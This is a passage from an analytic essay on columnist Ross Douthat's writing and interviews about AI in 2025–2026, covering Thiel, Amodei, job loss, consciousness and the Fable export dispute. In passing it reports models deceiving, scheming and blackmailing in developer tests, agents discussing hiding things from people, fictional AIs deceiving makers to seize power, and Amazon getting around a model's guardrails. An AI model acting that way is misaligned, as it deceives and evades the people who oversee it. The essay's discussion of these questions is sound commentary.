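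Douthat replied that he was an intelligence skeptic, in the sense that he thought intelligence probably had limits. This is the best evidence in the interview of what he thought. He was speaking in the first person to a guest who already agreed with him, so he can't have been playing devil's advocate, and he had written the same thing in 2023 and said it to Kokotajlo in May. A month after telling readers to be open to existential risk, he still doubted that intelligence was as powerful as the most extreme scenarios require.

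Douthat and Thiel may have been wrong about conformity, because AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had defeated many unconventional people. They may have been right about dementia, because a cure requires trials on patients whose disease develops over years, and more intelligence would only partly shorten those trials.

Douthat also asked whether AI might deepen stagnation by producing endless passable films and ideas while making people obsolete. Thiel thought this quite possible. The question builds on Douthat's first column on ChatGPT, so it probably reflects a real worry, though he raised it with Thiel only as a possibility.

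The best-known exchange followed from the third reason in Douthat's newsletter, the beliefs of the people building AI. Douthat said that many of them saw AI as a route to a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and that he assumed Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, and Douthat remarked on how long he was taking. Thiel said the question implied many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, but he also wanted to solve humanity's problems radically, including by transforming the body.

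Thiel's answer doesn't show that he was indifferent to extinction, though his pause made him look that way. Douthat assumed in his question that enduring means remaining roughly what we are, and a person who hopes to become immortal might hesitate over that without wanting anyone to die. Douthat believed that religion should support scientific progress. But he also believed that Christianity promises a perfected body and soul through God's grace, and that someone who tries to get them with machines is likely to end up in a dystopia. He had told Cowen in 2020 that he wouldn't welcome a transhuman revolution, and five years later he had a religious argument against one.

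Thiel instead feared a tyrannical world government. He argued that people worry about nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and that the usual remedy for such risks is a world government strong enough to control every laboratory. Its tyranny would be hard to escape because it would cover the whole world. Thiel identified this government with the Antichrist, the ruler who in Christian tradition opposes Christ at the end of history. Older writers struggled to explain how such a figure would win power. Thiel's explanation, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, was that "you talk about Armageddon nonstop." He thought the process had partly begun, since regulators in most countries already defer to American ones on drugs and nuclear reactors.

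Douthat, who had said on Conversations with Tyler in January that he was less apocalyptic than Thiel, raised two objections to the order of events. He argued that people would accept a world government in exchange for safety from AI only if they were convinced that AI was about to destroy them, which would require much more progress in AI first. He didn't yet see safety from technology as a powerful rallying cry. He also argued that twentieth-century dictatorships had failed partly because they couldn't know what was happening everywhere, and that a global one would need something like AI to watch its subjects.

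Douthat's first objection follows from a claim he had made to Kokotajlo, that people regulate badly against dangers they haven't lived through. He very likely believes it, since he used it against both Kokotajlo, who wanted more caution, and Thiel, who feared too much. The objection also weakens Thiel's case for pressing on regardless. If only a frightening burst of progress could create the demand for a world tyranny, then racing ahead makes the tyranny more likely, and modest safety rules adopted early might prevent it.

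Douthat then asked about Palantir. He suggested that an Antichrist who meant to stop technological progress might be very happy with the surveillance tools Thiel's company had already built, and that Thiel could therefore hasten the arrival of the Antichrist he was warning about. Thiel said he obviously didn't think he was doing that, and Douthat said he didn't think so either. According to The Nerd Reich's headline, the Times "Didn't Think to Ask" whether Thiel was the Antichrist. Douthat came fairly close to asking, but he quickly accepted Thiel's denial.

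### Amodei and the machines of loving grace

Douthat discussed religion with the writer Sam Harris that December. The published description of *Dogma, Tribe, and Truth* (Harris, 2025) lists "looming AI-driven upheaval" among their subjects. The phrase is the podcast's, so it is poor evidence of how large an upheaval Douthat expected. His conversation with Amodei, released on February 12, 2026, is more useful. He introduced it by asking whether the lords of artificial intelligence were on the side of the human race.

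Douthat started with the benefits, which Amodei had described in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). There Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and he hopes for cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He accepts some of Douthat's doubts, allowing that experiments take time, laws and habits slow things down, and some systems are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict much better than people can. But he concludes that these limits would leave room for enormous change within a decade. An intelligence skeptic could therefore agree with Amodei about the limits and still have to expect transformative AI.

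Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He told Douthat that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", a term from chess. For years after computers began beating the best players, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Amodei thought demand for engineers might even rise during this phase, but that the phase might be very brief. Workers had adapted to the shifts from farms to factories and from factories to offices, but those shifts took decades or longer, and he expected this one to take a few years.

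Vance's example of tellers and Amodei's example of chess players follow the same pattern, in which a machine first makes people more useful and later replaces them. The examples differ in how long the first stage lasts, the question of pace Douthat had raised in Rome. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, that Amodei was changing his message about job losses.

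Amodei's position on losing control of AI was between Kokotajlo's and that of people who dismiss the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published the month before, he rejected the idea that misalignment is inevitable but called it a real risk, because developers had already seen models deceive, scheme and blackmail in tests. He also told Douthat that obedient AI could be dangerous, because constitutional government relies partly on soldiers who would refuse an illegal order, and fully autonomous weapons would remove them. Douthat had worried in 2024 about who would command such powerful systems, and Amodei gave him a specific reason for that concern.

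Douthat's most specific questions to Amodei were about consciousness. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, gave itself a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious. Douthat asked whether Amodei would believe a model that said 72 percent. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether its models were conscious, or even what it would mean for one to be, but was open to the idea. The company had given its models a way to quit a task. They rarely used it, and mostly when the material was gory or involved the sexual abuse of children. Its researchers had also found activity inside the models that they associated with anxiety, but Amodei said this did not prove that a model felt anxious.

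A model's estimate of its own consciousness is weak evidence, because the model learned to talk about inner life from human writing and from its training. Douthat didn't argue that AI is or isn't conscious. He was more concerned with how people could stay in charge once many of them believed that an AI was conscious and found that it made better decisions than they did. That concern doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious, and it goes back to his 2023 column about people getting lost in the mirror.

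Douthat ended the interview with the Richard Brautigan poem that gave Amodei's essay its title, in which people return to nature, "all watched over by machines of loving grace". Douthat said this sounded like a dystopia, with human beings reduced to animals under kindly machines, and asked whether Amodei was on his side. Amodei answered that the poem could be read in several ways, and that a good ending might differ only slightly from some of the subtler bad ones. Douthat told him that people in his position would make unusually weighty moral choices, and wished him God's help with them.

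Douthat commits himself to more in that farewell than in his questions. It implies that he thinks AI might matter a great deal, though he gives no date and needn't expect superintelligence. He also places his hopes in a chief executive's conscience, whereas in 2018 he wanted societies to govern their technologies.

### Other episodes

In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, another episode of "Interesting Times", the guest described robots that deliver room service in Chinese hotels, self-driving cars, and drones that bring coffee. Robot waiters existed too but weren't yet widespread. Douthat had told Kokotajlo that customers would often prefer a human, and the Chinese examples suggest that this preference is weak for routine errands, though it may be much stronger for a teacher or a nurse. Douthat also told listeners that Washington had regulated the big American AI companies extremely lightly.

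Douthat hosted his last episode of the podcast on August 13, 2026. Nover (2026) had reported in July, in *Ross Douthat joins Bari Weiss's revamped '60 Minutes' after spate of firings*, that he was leaving the Times to become a correspondent for the CBS program *60 Minutes*. In October, Katz (2026) reported in *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* that he would also write for The Free Press. Guest hosts have since run the podcast, as Foster did in *MAGA Is Dead. A Cult of Personality Remains* (2026). Three episodes that autumn dealt with AI, but guest hosts rather than Douthat interviewed Nick Bostrom, Dwarkesh Patel and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios.

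## The columns of 2026

On January 31, 2026, twelve days before he released the Amodei interview, Douthat published a Times column titled "Pay More Attention to A.I." It also ran elsewhere as *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (2026). He had been reading a history of the conquistadors, and he compared AI to the Americas in the early 1500s, when Europeans had reached them but nobody in Europe understood what the discovery meant.

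Douthat compares predictions about AI to reports about the New World in 1500. Some of the people he talks to think AI will matter about as much as the internet, and he likens them to travelers reporting a chain of interesting islands, like the Azores but bigger. Others expect a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, like travelers promising whole continents over which empires would rise and fall. The boldest expect people to merge with their machines or be destroyed by them, and he compares them to Juan Ponce de León seeking the Fountain of Youth. The middle view proved correct about the Americas, but Douthat warns that this does not show which view of AI is right. He also warns that whatever is coming will come much faster than the changes in the New World, which took decades or centuries.

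The middle view was correct for Europeans, who gained empires and went on living recognizably human lives. History did rupture for the Aztecs and Incas, because disease and conquest killed most of their people and ended their states. Douthat places his readers in Europe, waiting for news, but people who fear superintelligence think humanity would be in the position of the Aztecs.

He admitted that he couldn't say which report was right. He doesn't write code, lives far from the Bay Area, and depends on conflicting testimony, some of it from people who, like the explorers seeking money for their next voyage, have reason to exaggerate. The comparison makes him sound a little more helpless than he was, because anyone in 2026 could give a coding agent a job and see how it did, while people in Seville had no such quick way to check the explorers' reports. He still needed other people's forecasts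 to judge what AI would be like in 2028.

Douthat wrote that expectations in the industry had cooled modestly at times in 2025, but that a new version of Anthropic's Claude and its coding agents had revived both the hopes and the fears. He sent readers who thought it was all hype to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents debate consciousness, invent religions and discuss how to hide things from people. He took it as a sign that "we're going somewhere strange at a very rapid speed." He couldn't say what anyone should decide about AI, and only urged readers to shift some of their attention to it from Donald Trump, Iran and the Epstein files.

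The essayist Freddie deBoer replied in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* that the press had covered little besides AI for three years. He was unimpressed by Moltbook because a program that writes text when a person prompts it will also do so when another program prompts it, and people had been making programs prompt each other since long before ChatGPT. He is right that Moltbook posts are poor evidence that the agents want to hide anything. He is less convincing when he adds that language models can't be thinking because they produce one token, or fragment of text, at a time. That describes how the output appears but leaves open what the model computes to choose each token.

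DeBoer mainly objected that transformative technology "insists upon itself". If indoor plumbing disappeared tomorrow, nobody would have to write an essay explaining why it had mattered. In 2026 he wanted proof of what AI was doing, not more predictions of what it would do. He also suspected that Douthat, who writes fantasy fiction, longed for a more enchanted world than the one in which people drag trash cans to the curb. That may be true of Douthat, but it has no bearing on AI.

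Douthat replied in a later column, agreeing that a big change won't need anyone to call attention to it once it arrives. But he said it might come as a flood instead of a slowly rising sea, so people should think about it in advance. DeBoer's test is good for recognizing a transformation that has already happened but bad for predicting one. One of deBoer's commenters pointed out that the automobile's importance wasn't obvious in 1880. The year's mathematical results have since supplied some of the proof deBoer asked for, though a theorem doesn't change daily life the way plumbing does.

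### Office work and simulated people

Douthat made a prediction about jobs on February 14 in "How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?", which also appears in the Oman Observer as *How fast can AI change the workplace?*. He was responding to "Something Big Is Happening", a widely read essay that Matt Shumer wrote with some help from AI. Shumer compared the moment to the early days of Covid-19, when most people didn't realize how completely their lives were about to change. He expected AI to replace many white-collar workers.

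Douthat called part of this argument "absolutely correct". He wrote that nobody could look at the models of early 2026 and deny that such tools can eventually replace a lot of human jobs. He questioned how fast this would happen, and whether it would fundamentally change human employment or only reshuffle it.

Douthat had told Kokotajlo that frictions would slow the building of robot factories, and he now applied the idea to offices. He argued that human workers have to fit AI into what a company does and will make false starts, so an employer who fires people early may regret it. Even where firing makes sense in theory, union rules, morale and politics get in the way. He expected many companies to hire less and let staff leave gradually, and he suspected that AI insiders underestimated these frictions.

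These frictions protect jobs at existing companies. A start-up that runs on AI agents from its first day has no staff to fire and no union to consult. If it can undercut an older firm, that firm's caution won't save its jobs for long. This could happen quickly in software, but a new hospital still needs licenses, buildings and the trust of patients.

Economists' findings on employment fit Douthat's expectation about hiring fairly well. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same occupations. Companies that avoid layoffs but stop hiring beginners would produce this pattern, although higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic might explain some of it. The data give little indication of how long the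 older workers' jobs will be safe.

Douthat gave two reasons for thinking most people would still have gainful work once companies had adapted. The first was that new technology has always brought fears of mass unemployment, but people have always found new kinds of work. The second was that people like a human touch. He borrowed examples from the economist Adam Ozimek, who notes that pianists survived the player piano and cashiers survived self-checkout.

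Kokotajlo had already answered the appeal to history by saying that AI could do the new jobs too. The piano is also a favorable example. When films gained sound around 1930, recorded music put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, and audiences didn't pay to keep them, even if they preferred live players.

Douthat then raised a problem with his second reason. Power looms and steel mills never imitated people, but AI does. Someone who deals with simulated people every day may adapt to them and come to prefer them to real people, who are messier. The preference for a human waiter or doctor would then fade. He thought AI's simulated personalities might matter more than its intelligence, because people are more likely to hand over power to an AI they regard as a friend than to one they regard as a tool, "with potentially existential consequences".

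This turns his 2023 worry about Sydney, that people would mistake a mirror for a person, into a way people could lose control of the future. The AI systems in *AI 2027* have to deceive their makers until they can seize power. In Douthat's version, people give the power away, so the systems needn't deceive anyone or be superintelligent, and even someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can believe it. But a lonely man's affection for a chatbot gives it influence over him, not control of an army or a power grid. For AI to gain that control, officials would have to share the attachment, or voters would have to demand authority for machines they loved. Douthat did not explain how either would happen.

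### A politics for the left

In the column that answered deBoer, *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat tried to work out what a politically minded person should do after paying attention. He admitted he was writing partly for himself. He found left-wing talk about AI incoherent, citing complaints about data centers' water use and warnings that plutocrats would oppress the world with technologies the same people called useless. He did not expect a full left-wing politics of AI until AI had changed the economy more drastically, but thought this became more likely with each new model. He wrote that AI seemed bound, at some scale, to increase wealth and restructure employment.

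The left would then have to decide what workers should demand. It could protect human jobs even where machines were more efficient. Douthat expected this to produce a lot of crude protectionism, like the kind that already keeps self-driving cars out of some cities. A better version would keep people in the loop to preserve their political control over the machines. The alternative was to claim a public share of the proceeds while letting AI do the work, perhaps through a universal income. Some technologists seemed almost eager for that bargain. OpenAI's Sam Altman had funded a basic-income experiment, and Musk had promised a "universal high income". Douthat wondered whether their enthusiasm would survive an actual tax, and how the deal would affect the balance of power between classes in the long run.

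These two policies give people different bargaining power, because workers whom an employer still needs can strike, while people who live on a dividend can only vote. A government that wanted to cut the dividend would have less to fear from them.

Douthat also asked whether the left should defend human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a worth that no machine or animal shares. He believed several left-wing habits of thought worked against it, including radical environmentalism and the reduction of the mind to brain chemistry. He asked why human agency should count for more than machine efficiency if there is no common human nature and no immaterial self. He was annoyed with progressives for dismissing AI's economic importance, but grateful that they often did so in the name of human exceptionalism.

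If machines feel nothing, a materialist has a fairly good answer: people can suffer and machines can't, so only people have interests to protect. That answer fails if a machine might be conscious, and Douthat's argument is stronger there. A materialist who believed that a chatbot could suffer would have to give its interests some weight. Douthat fears that many would give them as much weight as people's interests, in the name of autonomy and equality.

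He ended by leaving the right for another time.

### The machine god and the pope

Douthat wrote about consciousness again on May 9 in "The Atheist and the Machine God". According to the excerpts in New Savanna's *Douthat, A.I., and Pope Leo* (2026), he imagined three religious futures. AI might persuade people that their own minds are only computers, which would help atheism. It might instead make consciousness seem more mysterious and draw people to religion as a place to defend human exceptionalism. Or it might leave most people unsettled, neither clearly atheist nor devout. Silicon Valley already felt to him like the third future, because people there who weren't sure what they were building dabbled in Buddhist metaphysics or consulted Catholic priests.

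Douthat was responding to an essay by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had talked with Claude and come away inclined to think it conscious. Douthat thought the essay raised a good question for Darwinians, who hold that consciousness evolved because it was useful. If a machine can show the abilities we associate with conscious minds without being conscious, what was consciousness for?

This is less of a problem for Darwinians than Douthat suggests. Feathers help birds fly even though aircraft don't need them, and evolution may likewise have used consciousness for something that engineers can do another way. Douthat then favored the view that mind is fundamental to the universe, citing philosophers who are struck by how well experience matches behavior. Pain, for instance, feels bad and also makes us pull away. That argument would be just as strong without chatbots. The blogger at New Savanna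 doubted that consciousness was the main issue and was more curious about what the pope would say on idolatry.

Pope Leo XIV released his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 25. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he argued forcefully for regulation and criticized the concentration of computing resources among corporations and billionaires.

Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton and an editor-at-large of Compact, thought this far too mild. He complained in Compact that Pope Leo assumed generative AI was here to stay. He asked why the pope should not call for an age of resistance when large language models had been available to the public for less than a presidential term.

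Douthat's reply, *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, appeared in June. He shared some of the disappointment, since he had wanted Leo to say more about how strange AI is and why it inspires messianic hopes and apocalyptic fears. But he thought a call for mass resistance came too late to eliminate AI, which had already created too much wealth and drawn in too many institutions. He also thought the call came too early, because people restrain a technology only after its harms become undeniable, as he had told Kokotajlo the year before.

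Together these claims create a problem he doesn't fully address. If AI is too entrenched to abolish now, it will be more entrenched by the time its harms are undeniable. His examples support only part of what he hopes for. Reformers tamed factories long after factories had become indispensable, but did not abolish them. Waiting may therefore leave room for regulation while making abolition less likely.

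Douthat added a religious reason for patience. A Christian, he wrote, can reasonably trust God to leave people enough time to tame AI or even to get rid of it. He allowed one exception, that AI might be the final technological temptation, against which popes and columnists would be powerless. Readers without his faith can't use this argument, and a Christian might hesitate too, since God has allowed plagues and wars that killed millions before anyone learned how to prevent them.

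Douthat argued that people who believe AI threatens human existence should favor incremental regulation, even if they want a moratorium, and that those who fear for the culture should say plainly which uses are wrong. Students who cheat with AI are doing something gravely wrong, he wrote, and outsourcing a chapter to it should end a novelist's career. Christians should be told that treating a bot as a girlfriend or boyfriend is a sin. He didn't expect such judgments to prevent the disruption, but he hoped they would spread until almost everyone shared them and that people could build on them afterward.

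### Conti's case for resistance

Douthat had put off the question of what the right should do about AI. Conti gave an answer on July 13, in a long essay for Compact that doesn't name Douthat. Conti wants to limit the spread of "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning systems that mimic human personality and compete with human writers and artists, and to end the pursuit of superintelligence. He says that most critics talk about future harms, but that existing AI is already making people less free and less capable.

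He argues that conservatives in particular can't favor letting AI advance and regulating it later, because they don't trust regulators to do it well. He thinks suppression is possible, and points out that laws and customs severely restrict human cloning. He believes that full automation would destroy democracy and capitalism. Political scientists speak of a "resource curse" in countries where rulers can live off oil and so needn't bargain with taxpayers. AI could have the same effect everywhere, and if robots also did the fighting, governments wouldn't need their citizens as workers or soldiers. Capitalism would collapse because it depends on wages and effort, which wouldn't matter much if machines produced everything.

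Conti's argument about freedom bears most directly on Douthat's moral advice. Fifteen years ago, he says, only a third of Americans with mobile phones had smartphones. Within a decade it was effectively impossible to hold many jobs or attend many schools without one, though Congress never required anybody to buy one. He expects AI to become compulsory in the same way. He says professors can no longer usefully assign essays because cheating is so common, which deprives honest students of one of the best ways to learn to think. He accepts that the cheats are to blame but considers this irrelevant, since teachers would still be assigning papers if nobody had invented the technology.

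Douthat's condemnations might still work where somebody can check. A novelist has a reputation to lose, and a church can teach its members about chatbots. In a large lecture course, where a teacher often can't tell who wrote what, a supervised exam will do more than disapproval.

Conti's smartphone example also supports Douthat. Conti thinks most people might prefer that the smartphone had never existed but still can't coordinate to get rid of it. If AI spreads the same way, the time for resistance may be short or already past. Cloning is a weak precedent, because few people wanted to clone anyone and no country feared military defeat without it. A government could restrict companion chatbots at home much more easily than it could end the pursuit of superintelligence, which would require other countries to stop too. Other conservatives reject the whole aim, including Pethokoukis (2026), who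 wrote in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* that he "couldn't disagree more".

### The fight over Fable

By June, Douthat was also writing about which people would control AI. He published "The Battle With Anthropic Is the Start of a New Kind of Conflict" on June 16, and New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026) quotes it at length. In his telling, Anthropic had declined two months earlier to release its model Mythos to the public, citing safety, and later released Fable, a version with guardrails. Amazon, an Anthropic investor and customer, found a way around some of the guardrails. The Trump administration judged Anthropic's response unsatisfactory and used its export powers to bar every foreign national in the United States, and everyone abroad, from using Fable. Anthropic treated this as an order to shut the model down.

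Douthat thought such fights were bound to continue and escalate whoever was in office, because AI held too much potential power. At home, governments would want a veto over AI companies without destroying their ability to innovate, and the companies would want to keep control of their models. This could end in de facto nationalization or in a corporate takeover of the government. Companies might also grow more ruthless with one another if they believed that the winner would take everything. Abroad, he expected the United States and China to compete for supremacy while everyone else tried to keep some independence. He read the ban as a warning to other countries that if their economies depended on American AI, Washington could cut off their access.

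In 2024, after the controversy over Gemini's historical pictures, Douthat worried about who would command a godlike AI if its builders' predictions came true. In the Fable column he predicted a struggle for control even without superintelligence, because a model good enough to run much of an economy would be worth fighting over.

The episode also fits poorly with his view that governments act only after visible harm. In his account, Washington intervened because somebody had found a way past the guardrails, and he mentions no disaster. Fear of Chinese spying seems to have been enough. But the intervention was a temporary use of an existing power, well short of a lasting system of regulation. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video published with Camosy's *The massive opportunity hidden inside the AI revolution* (2026).

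The Fable column appears to be Douthat's last Times column about AI. Commonweal dates his farewell column to August 8 and quotes its opening, in which he says that for many years his main antagonist was the elite consensus of the early Obama era, a worldview he thought Silicon Valley moguls shared. First Things' *The Douthat Decade* reports that he moved to television because he no longer quite knew what was going on or what to think about it. The tribute also praises his account of the digital bottleneck but faults him for portraying the loss of familiar institutions as inevitable, when particular companies were speeding it up. That criticism of the bottleneck essay is fair, but it applies less to the Fable column, where he named the companies and expected governments to fight them.
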